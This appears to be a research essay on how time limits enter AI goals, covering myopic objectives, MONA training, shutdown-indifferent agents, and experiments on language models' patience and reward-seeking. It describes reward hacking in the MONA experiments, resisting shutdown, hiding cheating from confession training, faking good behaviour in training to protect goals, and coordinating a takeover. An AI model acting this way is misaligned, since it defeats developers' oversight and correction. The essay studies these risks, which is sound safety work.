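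The agent might also dislike being edited, or find the edit too harmful to its other aims. Miller and Yampolskiy compare the agent to a person who wants to marry someone extremely charitable but minds that such people often put strangers before their family. This person could resolve the conflict by learning not to mind the neglect, but might feel that this would change too much of who they are.

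A third reason is that the agent may be able to control its later selves without changing what they want. It could leave them fewer resources, or less intelligence and information. A later self would then know what its earlier self wanted and that the earlier self had been better at making decisions. If their preferences mostly agreed, the later self might follow the old plan rather than risk a bad choice. The method fails if the later self will face more situations than the earlier one can foresee.

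Binding a later self also preserves the window, unlike an edit. Cohen and Elliott mention investors who can only buy an asset and hold it, and who therefore never depart from their first plan, whatever they come to prefer. If an agent at step s could bind itself in this way for the rest of its window, the restriction would end at step s+N. The agent would then have a full window again and a reason to bind itself for another N steps. From outside, it would look like an agent with a resetting limit.

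Two other reasons to delay the edit apply only if the agent cares about the distant future. An AGI might hide its ability to edit itself until it was strong enough to escape human control. Or it might be in such a hurry to reach distant galaxies, before the expansion of the universe put them out of reach, that it wouldn't spare the few nanoseconds an edit takes. These reasons could sway an agent with weights of 1/(1+d), since it gives every future outcome some weight. They hardly apply to an agent with a one-week window. If it put off the edit for a month, the deadline it then set would fall in a week that it doesn't care about now.

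The last reason is that the recipe needs a count of the time since the edit, and clocks that move fast or sit near a large mass run slow compared with others. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine an AGI that sends a copy of itself to another solar system. Suppose both copies have a deadline ten years after departure, measured by their own clocks. If the traveller returns when twelve years have passed at home and six on board, it still has four years that count and the copy that stayed has none, so they no longer share any time to plan for, even though they began with the same goal.

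### Freezing, rewinding or keeping

A goal can also be relative to a person instead of a time, and "me" raises much the same problem as "now". A comment on Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* gives the example of an egoist who is about to be copied. One of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist hopes that this copy will give the two units to the other. But the copy will also be an egoist, so it will take the one unit for itself. The original therefore has a reason to stop being that kind of egoist before it is copied.

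Wei Dai considers an agent that starts out caring about everyone and, with each observation it makes, stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. Such an AI would see that further changes would work against its current values, so it would replace its changing values with a fixed copy of the current ones. Everitt and colleagues note a similar risk that AI systems that learn their values over time may turn themselves into systems that no longer learn. In each case the agent freezes the values it has when it becomes able to do so. An agent whose goal covers the next N steps would turn that rolling window into a fixed deadline in the same way.

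Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the same pattern in decision theory. The parent agent assumes that its choices have no effect on earlier predictions of them, so it does badly in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor pays more to agents it expects to leave some money behind. If the parent can write a successor, it writes one that leaves the money behind only if the predictor examined the successor and not the parent. The successor's choices therefore keep depending on when it was written, though nothing in the puzzle itself explains why that moment should matter.

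Wei Dai thinks people might respond differently, because they don't judge their values only by those same values. Someone might decide that letting observations narrow their concern was a mistake, and restore their values to an earlier state. If they went back far enough, they would no longer be selfish.

For a rolling window, the result of rewinding depends on what the agent thinks went wrong. If an agent with a five-step window decides at step 20 that the window should never have moved, it goes back to counting steps 1 to 5, which are over, and has nothing left to care about. If it decides instead that what it cares about should never have depended on the current step, it has no reason to stop caring at any step, and the limit disappears. An agent that judges edits only by its current weights would make neither change, since either would lose it rewards inside its window.

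Wei Dai also mentions keeping the inconsistent values and accepting the consequences. Some AI alignment researchers have a practical reason to want this. They call a goal "myopic" if its weights change with the moment of choice in a way that no single list of dated weights can capture. For example, a system that predicts the next item in a sequence should predict each item accurately without regard to later ones. If it gave up accuracy on one item to make later items easier to predict, it would improve its overall score by manipulating the people who relied on it.

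A goal covering the next N steps is easier to preserve when N is one, because the system then has no motive to edit itself. When N is two or more, the designer must either block the edit or make sure the system would lose more by editing itself than it would gain from having its next self pursue its current goal.

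## Time limits in the goals of trained AI systems

Training rewards a model only for what happens within an episode, so comparing each time limit with the episode helps show which ones the model's goal could end up with.

Suppose every episode lasts 100 steps and the next one starts at step 101. At step 1, a model whose goal covers a rolling window of 20 steps counts only steps 1 to 20. At step 82, its window covers steps 82 to 101, which includes the first step of the next episode. This short-sighted goal is therefore a beyond-episode goal for the last 19 steps of every episode.

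| Limit | Counted at step 1 | Counted at step 50 | Counted at step 95 | Reaches past the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window of 20 steps | 1 to 20 | 50 to 69 | 95 to 114 | from step 82 |
| Window of 100 steps | 1 to 100 | 50 to 149 | 95 to 194 | from step 2 |
| Deadline at step 60 | 1 to 60 | 50 to 60 | none | never |
| Deadline at step 150 | 1 to 150 | 50 to 150 | 95 to 150 | always |
| Resetting limit | 1 to 100 | 50 to 100 | 95 to 100 | never |

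A window must be 100 steps long to cover the whole episode at step 1, so it extends past the episode's end at every later step. Only the resetting limit always covers exactly the steps that can still affect the model's reward.

A goal with a deadline at step 60 covers nothing after the episode, but from step 61 on the model has no preferences, in this episode or any later one. Training would soon correct that. A deadline could survive many episodes only if it fell near or after the end of training, and until then the model would behave almost exactly like one with no time limit.

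### What training can correct

Training changes a time limit only where the limit reduces the model's reward. Suppose that at step 10 the model can give up 10 units of reward to gain 30 at step 40. With the 20-step window, it does not make this trade, because step 40 lies outside the window, and it misses a net gain of 20. At step 90, it can give up 10 units to gain 30 at step 105. It makes this trade because the window reaches step 109, but the 30 units arrive in the next episode, so the current episode's total is 10 lower. Training would penalise both choices. A model with no time limit would make only the second mistake, and a model with a resetting limit would make neither.

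If nothing the model does can affect the next episode, the second offer never arises, and an unlimited goal scores as well as a resetting one. A model with the short window still loses reward whenever an investment takes more than 19 steps to yield a return. Ordinary training on long tasks therefore penalizes short windows more than unlimited goals.

Training on longer episodes still puts no direct pressure on a model to develop goals that extend beyond the episode. But Carlsmith suspects that it makes such goals somewhat more likely, because it gives the model more practice in reasoning about distant consequences.

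Rewarding a model for decisions that merely look good in the long run adds another risk. An overseer might correctly judge that a decision will make a company successful in three years, but be unable to tell whether it will also do harm elsewhere. Training would then not distinguish between several long-term goals, and the model might acquire one the developers didn't intend.

Gradient descent might even lengthen a model's time limit. Suppose a model's short-term curiosity lowers its reward. If it cared about satisfying that curiosity years from now, it might behave perfectly in training to avoid being modified, and so score higher. But gradient descent makes tiny changes, each of which has to improve the score. Carlsmith doubts that a slightly longer horizon would help, since the model might still be unable to escape modification within that time. Similarly, a tiny change to the brain of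 a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family wouldn't make him devote himself to the distant future. Carlsmith doesn't rule out that gradient descent could lengthen the limit, because people have poor intuitions about what many small changes can add up to, as they once did about the evolution of eyes.

### Crediting actions only for their near consequences

Developers can change which time limit scores best. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"), a method that credits each action only with the reward at that step plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can reward far-sighted actions, but has to judge them by how promising they look, without seeing their results.

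In a longer version, training credits an action with the rewards from the present step through M steps ahead, plus the overseer's approval for the step after those. This directly trains a rolling window of M+1 steps. The approval is used like a chess program's score for the last position it reaches.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent could gain from controlling the state, reward and approval at the current step, but not any later state or reward. An ordinary agent could gain from controlling everything up to the end of the episode. A MONA agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action, but not by preparing a later deception.

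The researchers tested this in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. It earned high reward, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code, because it got no reward at the first step for making the second step easier.

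In the second setting, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, the right decision matched nationality every time but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries, for example describing the same finances more negatively for an English woman than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality on an application sharply reduced this model's performance but not that of the MONA model, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

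The third setting allowed longer plans. An agent on a grid had to push a block into a hole in view of a camera, and the episode ended when the camera detected a block going in. The agent could cheat by pushing one block in front of the camera, which let it score twice. It didn't cheat with the shortest horizon, but cheated more as the horizon grew. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, though even with very noisy approval, some horizons gave good results without cheating.

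The grid agent makes a new M-step plan at every step, as a naive agent does. A language model trained with this objective would be closer to a sophisticated agent, because its score depends on its later actions, each of which has its own window. Farquhar and colleagues remark that this makes the effects of training with longer windows hard to predict. The same problem arises in the game between an agent's successive selves.

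The approval can also bring distant outcomes back into the model's goal. In the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish the job and based the approval on the result. Hidden nationality signals returned, even though training still credited each action only with its own reward and approval. MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step. It also misses good plans that no overseer would have recognised, such as the move that baffled experts in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems.

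These experiments show what models learned to do, but they don't establish what the models want. Farquhar and colleagues claim only that MONA removes an incentive that ordinary training creates, and a model might still carry out long plans because of a character that developers gave it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that MONA favours models that care only about the credit for their current action, but that it could also produce a mix of other motives.

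### Making an agent indifferent to how long it runs

One worry about long-term goals is that a model would resist being shut down. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, tries to prevent this without a time limit. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is one possible life of the agent, ending in shutdown. The agent prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but it chooses at random between a shorter and a longer one, however much either is improved.

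In Thornley's example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow or resist shutdown. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip at step 1 and has a 10% chance of making two more at step 2. If it resists, it makes none at step 1 but has a 90% chance of making two at step 2. Resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing shutdown yields 1.2, so an agent whose window, deadline or episode covers both steps would resist.

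Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length. If it runs for one step, allowing shutdown gives it one paperclip instead of none. If it runs for two, allowing shutdown gives it three instead of two. It therefore allows shutdown. Thornley calls this property neutrality, meaning that the agent never gives anything up to make one length of life more likely than another. Under a stronger version, the agent maximises its expected results as if it were certain that it couldn't affect its chance of shutdown at any step. Such an agent can still act now for a benefit that arrives a thousand steps later.

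Neutrality prevents resistance only if the agent loses something by resisting, such as the paperclip at step 1. The agent's preferences are also incomplete. A person has incomplete preferences if, for example, they can't choose between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still can't when the mint comes with chocolate chips, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Traders can exploit some agents with incomplete preferences. Thornley replies that the agent can be resolute, meaning that it sticks to its earlier plans. Philosophers may call that irrational, but a developer only needs the agent to behave this way, and an agent that does has no reason to complete its preferences.

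*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a test by Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid where pressing a button postponed shutdown. The agents received less reward for repeatedly choosing the same episode length. They learned to choose almost evenly between lengths while collecting nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

### Steps, keystrokes and calendar time

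Carlsmith defines an episode as a stretch of calendar time, but a model may measure time differently, such as by simulated steps, the words it has read and written, or the computations it can make before answering. These measures may not match calendar time, because training can pause, a simulation can run at any speed, and a user can take days to reply.

For example, a model might learn that it has 100 keystrokes for each task. If each keystroke takes a second in training, 100 keystrokes take under two minutes. If the model can later act only once a day, they take more than three months. Carlsmith thinks this uncertainty makes beyond-episode goals more likely, because a goal stays within the episode only if its limit fits a particular amount of calendar time. The limit could also become shorter in calendar time if the model ran faster after training.

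A goal can also be limited to the episode without referring to time. For example, a model's goal might be to give an honest answer, with no preference about what the answer leads to.

Experiments suggest that language models track calendar time mainly by reading clocks. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave three agents 222 tasks and asked them to work for set times, from about a minute to 60 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Astra worked about 12 times as long, Sol 5 times and Fable 1.9 times. Fable mostly worked until the task was done, as if its goal were to complete the task rather than to work for the requested time.

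An agent can keep to a time limit without working for all of the time allowed. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed, the agent appeared to finish and then explicitly slept.

They also asked the agents how long finished runs had taken. With the usual time cues, Sol's typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.07. Without timestamps and similar clues, it was off by a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's were off by a factor of about 2.6. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, tested four model families on 68 tasks and found that they overestimated how long the tasks would take by a factor of four to seven. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) found that telling models about the time during timed negotiations changed the outcomes, which suggests that they often failed to track it themselves.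 But *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) found that models can link the amount of text produced to elapsed time.

A model without a clock could therefore badly misjudge a limit in hours, whether fixed or rolling. A limit in steps or words avoids this problem, but the same limit may cover very different amounts of calendar time. A model with a resetting limit needs information about when its episode ends. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko mention an investigation in which agents, apparently from internal OpenAI runs, used an outside signal to find out when their runs would end and shared information between runs on public wikis. A model might share information this way because its goal extends beyond its own run, or only to get help with its current task.

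### What models choose when rewards come later

Most experiments on language models' patience use money, which the models can't spend. *EconEvals* (2025) asks a model to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum in a month, six months, a year or five years. The test therefore measures what the model thinks a user should do. If the answers are consistent enough, the researchers calculate the interest rate they imply. At 5% a year, for example, $100 now is worth about $105 in a year and $128 in five.

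*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a choice between a smaller payment sooner and a larger one later, with the later payments ranging from about $25 to $85. In most models, including several that reason before answering, willingness to wait didn't vary with the reward and the delay in the regular way that discounting implies.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models were more patient than people on a standard questionnaire that estimates how quickly a reward loses value with delay. A reward lost half its value after about 77 days for people in the comparison group, and after more than 200 days for the models. Reasoning before answering made a small model less patient and a somewhat larger one more patient.

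The same researchers tested whether models can follow a deadline stated in a question. They gave 30 models 960 investment questions, each offering $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years. In some questions, the user needed the result within one to five years, so only the first option could help. On these, Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, chose the ten-year option about half the time, mostly because of the order in which the options appeared. Leading models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude family got 95% to 100% right, though the smaller Claude models used a simple rule that failed at longer horizons. The test doesn't show whether the models' own goals have deadlines.

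Rios-Sialer and colleagues also added a signal to Qwen's internal activity, which multiplied the odds of it favouring a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Stronger signals made its writing worse.

In one conversation in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model answered a similar money question, then wrote that it had used "a model of common human decision-making" and had no preferences of its own. Models' explanations of their own answers aren't always reliable, but this one is plausible because such questions are common in the psychology literature that models learn from.

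Models, like people, answer these money questions at a single evaluation time, so their answers can't show whether the time limit is a fixed deadline or a rolling window.

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) tested whether models would give up points in a game because of outcomes that might matter to the models themselves. Eight models scored one, two or three points by naming that number. In five of the game's six versions, naming three also brought a threat, such as shutdown, deletion or more human oversight, which varied in severity from 0 to 10. In the sixth, naming two earned free time. Of the 48 combinations of model and version, only 5 showed a coherent trade-off and 26 showed none.

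A model might avoid shutdown only so that it can keep scoring points. To test this, the researchers repeated the game and told the models it was the final round. Models with that motive should then have stopped avoiding shutdown, but they didn't do so consistently. The study comes closer to measuring a model's own goals than questions about money do, though the threats were still hypothetical and newer models may behave differently.

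Even a model's real choices can be hard to interpret, because discounting and limited planning depth can look alike. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates both together. Three open-weight models played resource-sharing games of one to five rounds. The researchers fitted one number for how much a model discounts later rounds and another for how often it looks only one round ahead, alongside its concern for money, equality and the environment. A model that contributes little to a shared fund may be selfish, impatient or bad at planning, and the method estimates how well each explanation fits.

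Abels and colleagues inferred AI models' preferences from 15 questionnaire-style tests, but these preferences didn't consistently predict how the models played the games. A mathematical description of behavior fitted to one game had some success in predicting play in the others. The tests covered concern for others, equality and the environment, not patience. Most of the models were also told what to value, so their choices partly reflect how well they followed those instructions. Still, the mismatch between test answers and play is a reason not to treat a model's answers about money as evidence of how far ahead its own goals extend.

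### Wanting reward in one episode or in all of them

Training might produce a model whose goal is reward itself. If that goal covers only reward in the current episode, it has a resetting limit. If it covers reward for every copy of the model, it is a beyond-episode goal, which also extends to other episodes running at the same time.

The goal of getting reward in all episodes may come before the narrower goal of getting it only in the current one. Much of the text a model learns from describes an AI system as a single thing with one name, so the model may think of all its copies as itself before anyone trains it with rewards. Training then corrects the wider goal only if episodes can affect one another. In "confessions" training, for instance, a model reports in a separate episode whether it cheated in an earlier one. A model that wanted reward in all episodes might hide the cheating so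 that developers wouldn't close the loophole, which would lower its score on the confession.

A model with the wider goal might also learn to behave well in training so that the goal survives. Whether it does depends partly on how much calendar time the goal covers. If the model cares about all its copies but only over the next few days, it has no reason to resist a change to its goal that takes effect next month. It would keep sacrificing reward in the current episode, and training could remove the goal.

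For a near-future model that seeks reward in one of these ways, a tentative 2026 estimate gives a 55% chance that it wants reward only in the current episode, 25% that it has the wider goal and protects it, and 20% that it has the wider goal but doesn't protect it. The 55% figure rests on the expectation that models won't yet be good at protecting their goals, that their sense of self is easy to change, and that episodes will often affect one another. Developers' testing could favour models that protect the wider goal, since those would try to pass every check.

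A resetting limit is reassuring only if the episode is short. Redwood Research points out that a model might treat its entire deployment as one episode, which would give it much more time to seize control of its reward. The model might also care about later events if it expected that an AI system that had taken power could retroactively reward it for helping.

A model could instead care only about the credit for its current action. If training gives a single reward at the end of an episode, such a model behaves like one that wants reward for the whole episode. If rewards arrive at several steps with geometric discounting, the model at each step still has no reason to constrain its choice at the next, as the rescaling rule implies. With other ways of assigning credit, the model can have conflicting goals at successive steps, which might make it harder to coordinate a takeover across them.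 Redwood Research finds this only somewhat reassuring, because a model that gained control of the rewards could easily reward its earlier actions retroactively.

### Whether reflection would lengthen a goal

Early in training, a model may have no definite goal, only habits and impulses that favour collecting gold coins. Some researchers expect that it will at some point try to clarify its goals. Carlsmith describes how it might then settle on collecting as many coins as possible over all time. Similarly, people evolved mostly short-term desires, but a few concluded from moral philosophy that they should try to improve the very distant future.

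Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on this comparison. Many people never reflect in this way and still do difficult intellectual work, so capable models may not need to either. People who do reflect often choose short-term goals, and a model whose impulses all concern the current episode might do the same.

Redwood Research gives two reasons why a model's desire for reward might not survive reflection. A model that also has a few weak long-term goals may end up pursuing those instead, because a short-term goal gives it little reason to preserve the short-term one for the future. The idea of reward may also become hard to apply as a model's options grow, since it is unclear what a desire for reward implies for a model that fully controls its own rewards.

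More speculatively, a model might come to see the boundary between episodes as arbitrary, or to feel for its other copies what it feels for itself. The first idea is the arbitrariness argument applied to a time limit that resets, and a follower of Hume would reject the argument here too.
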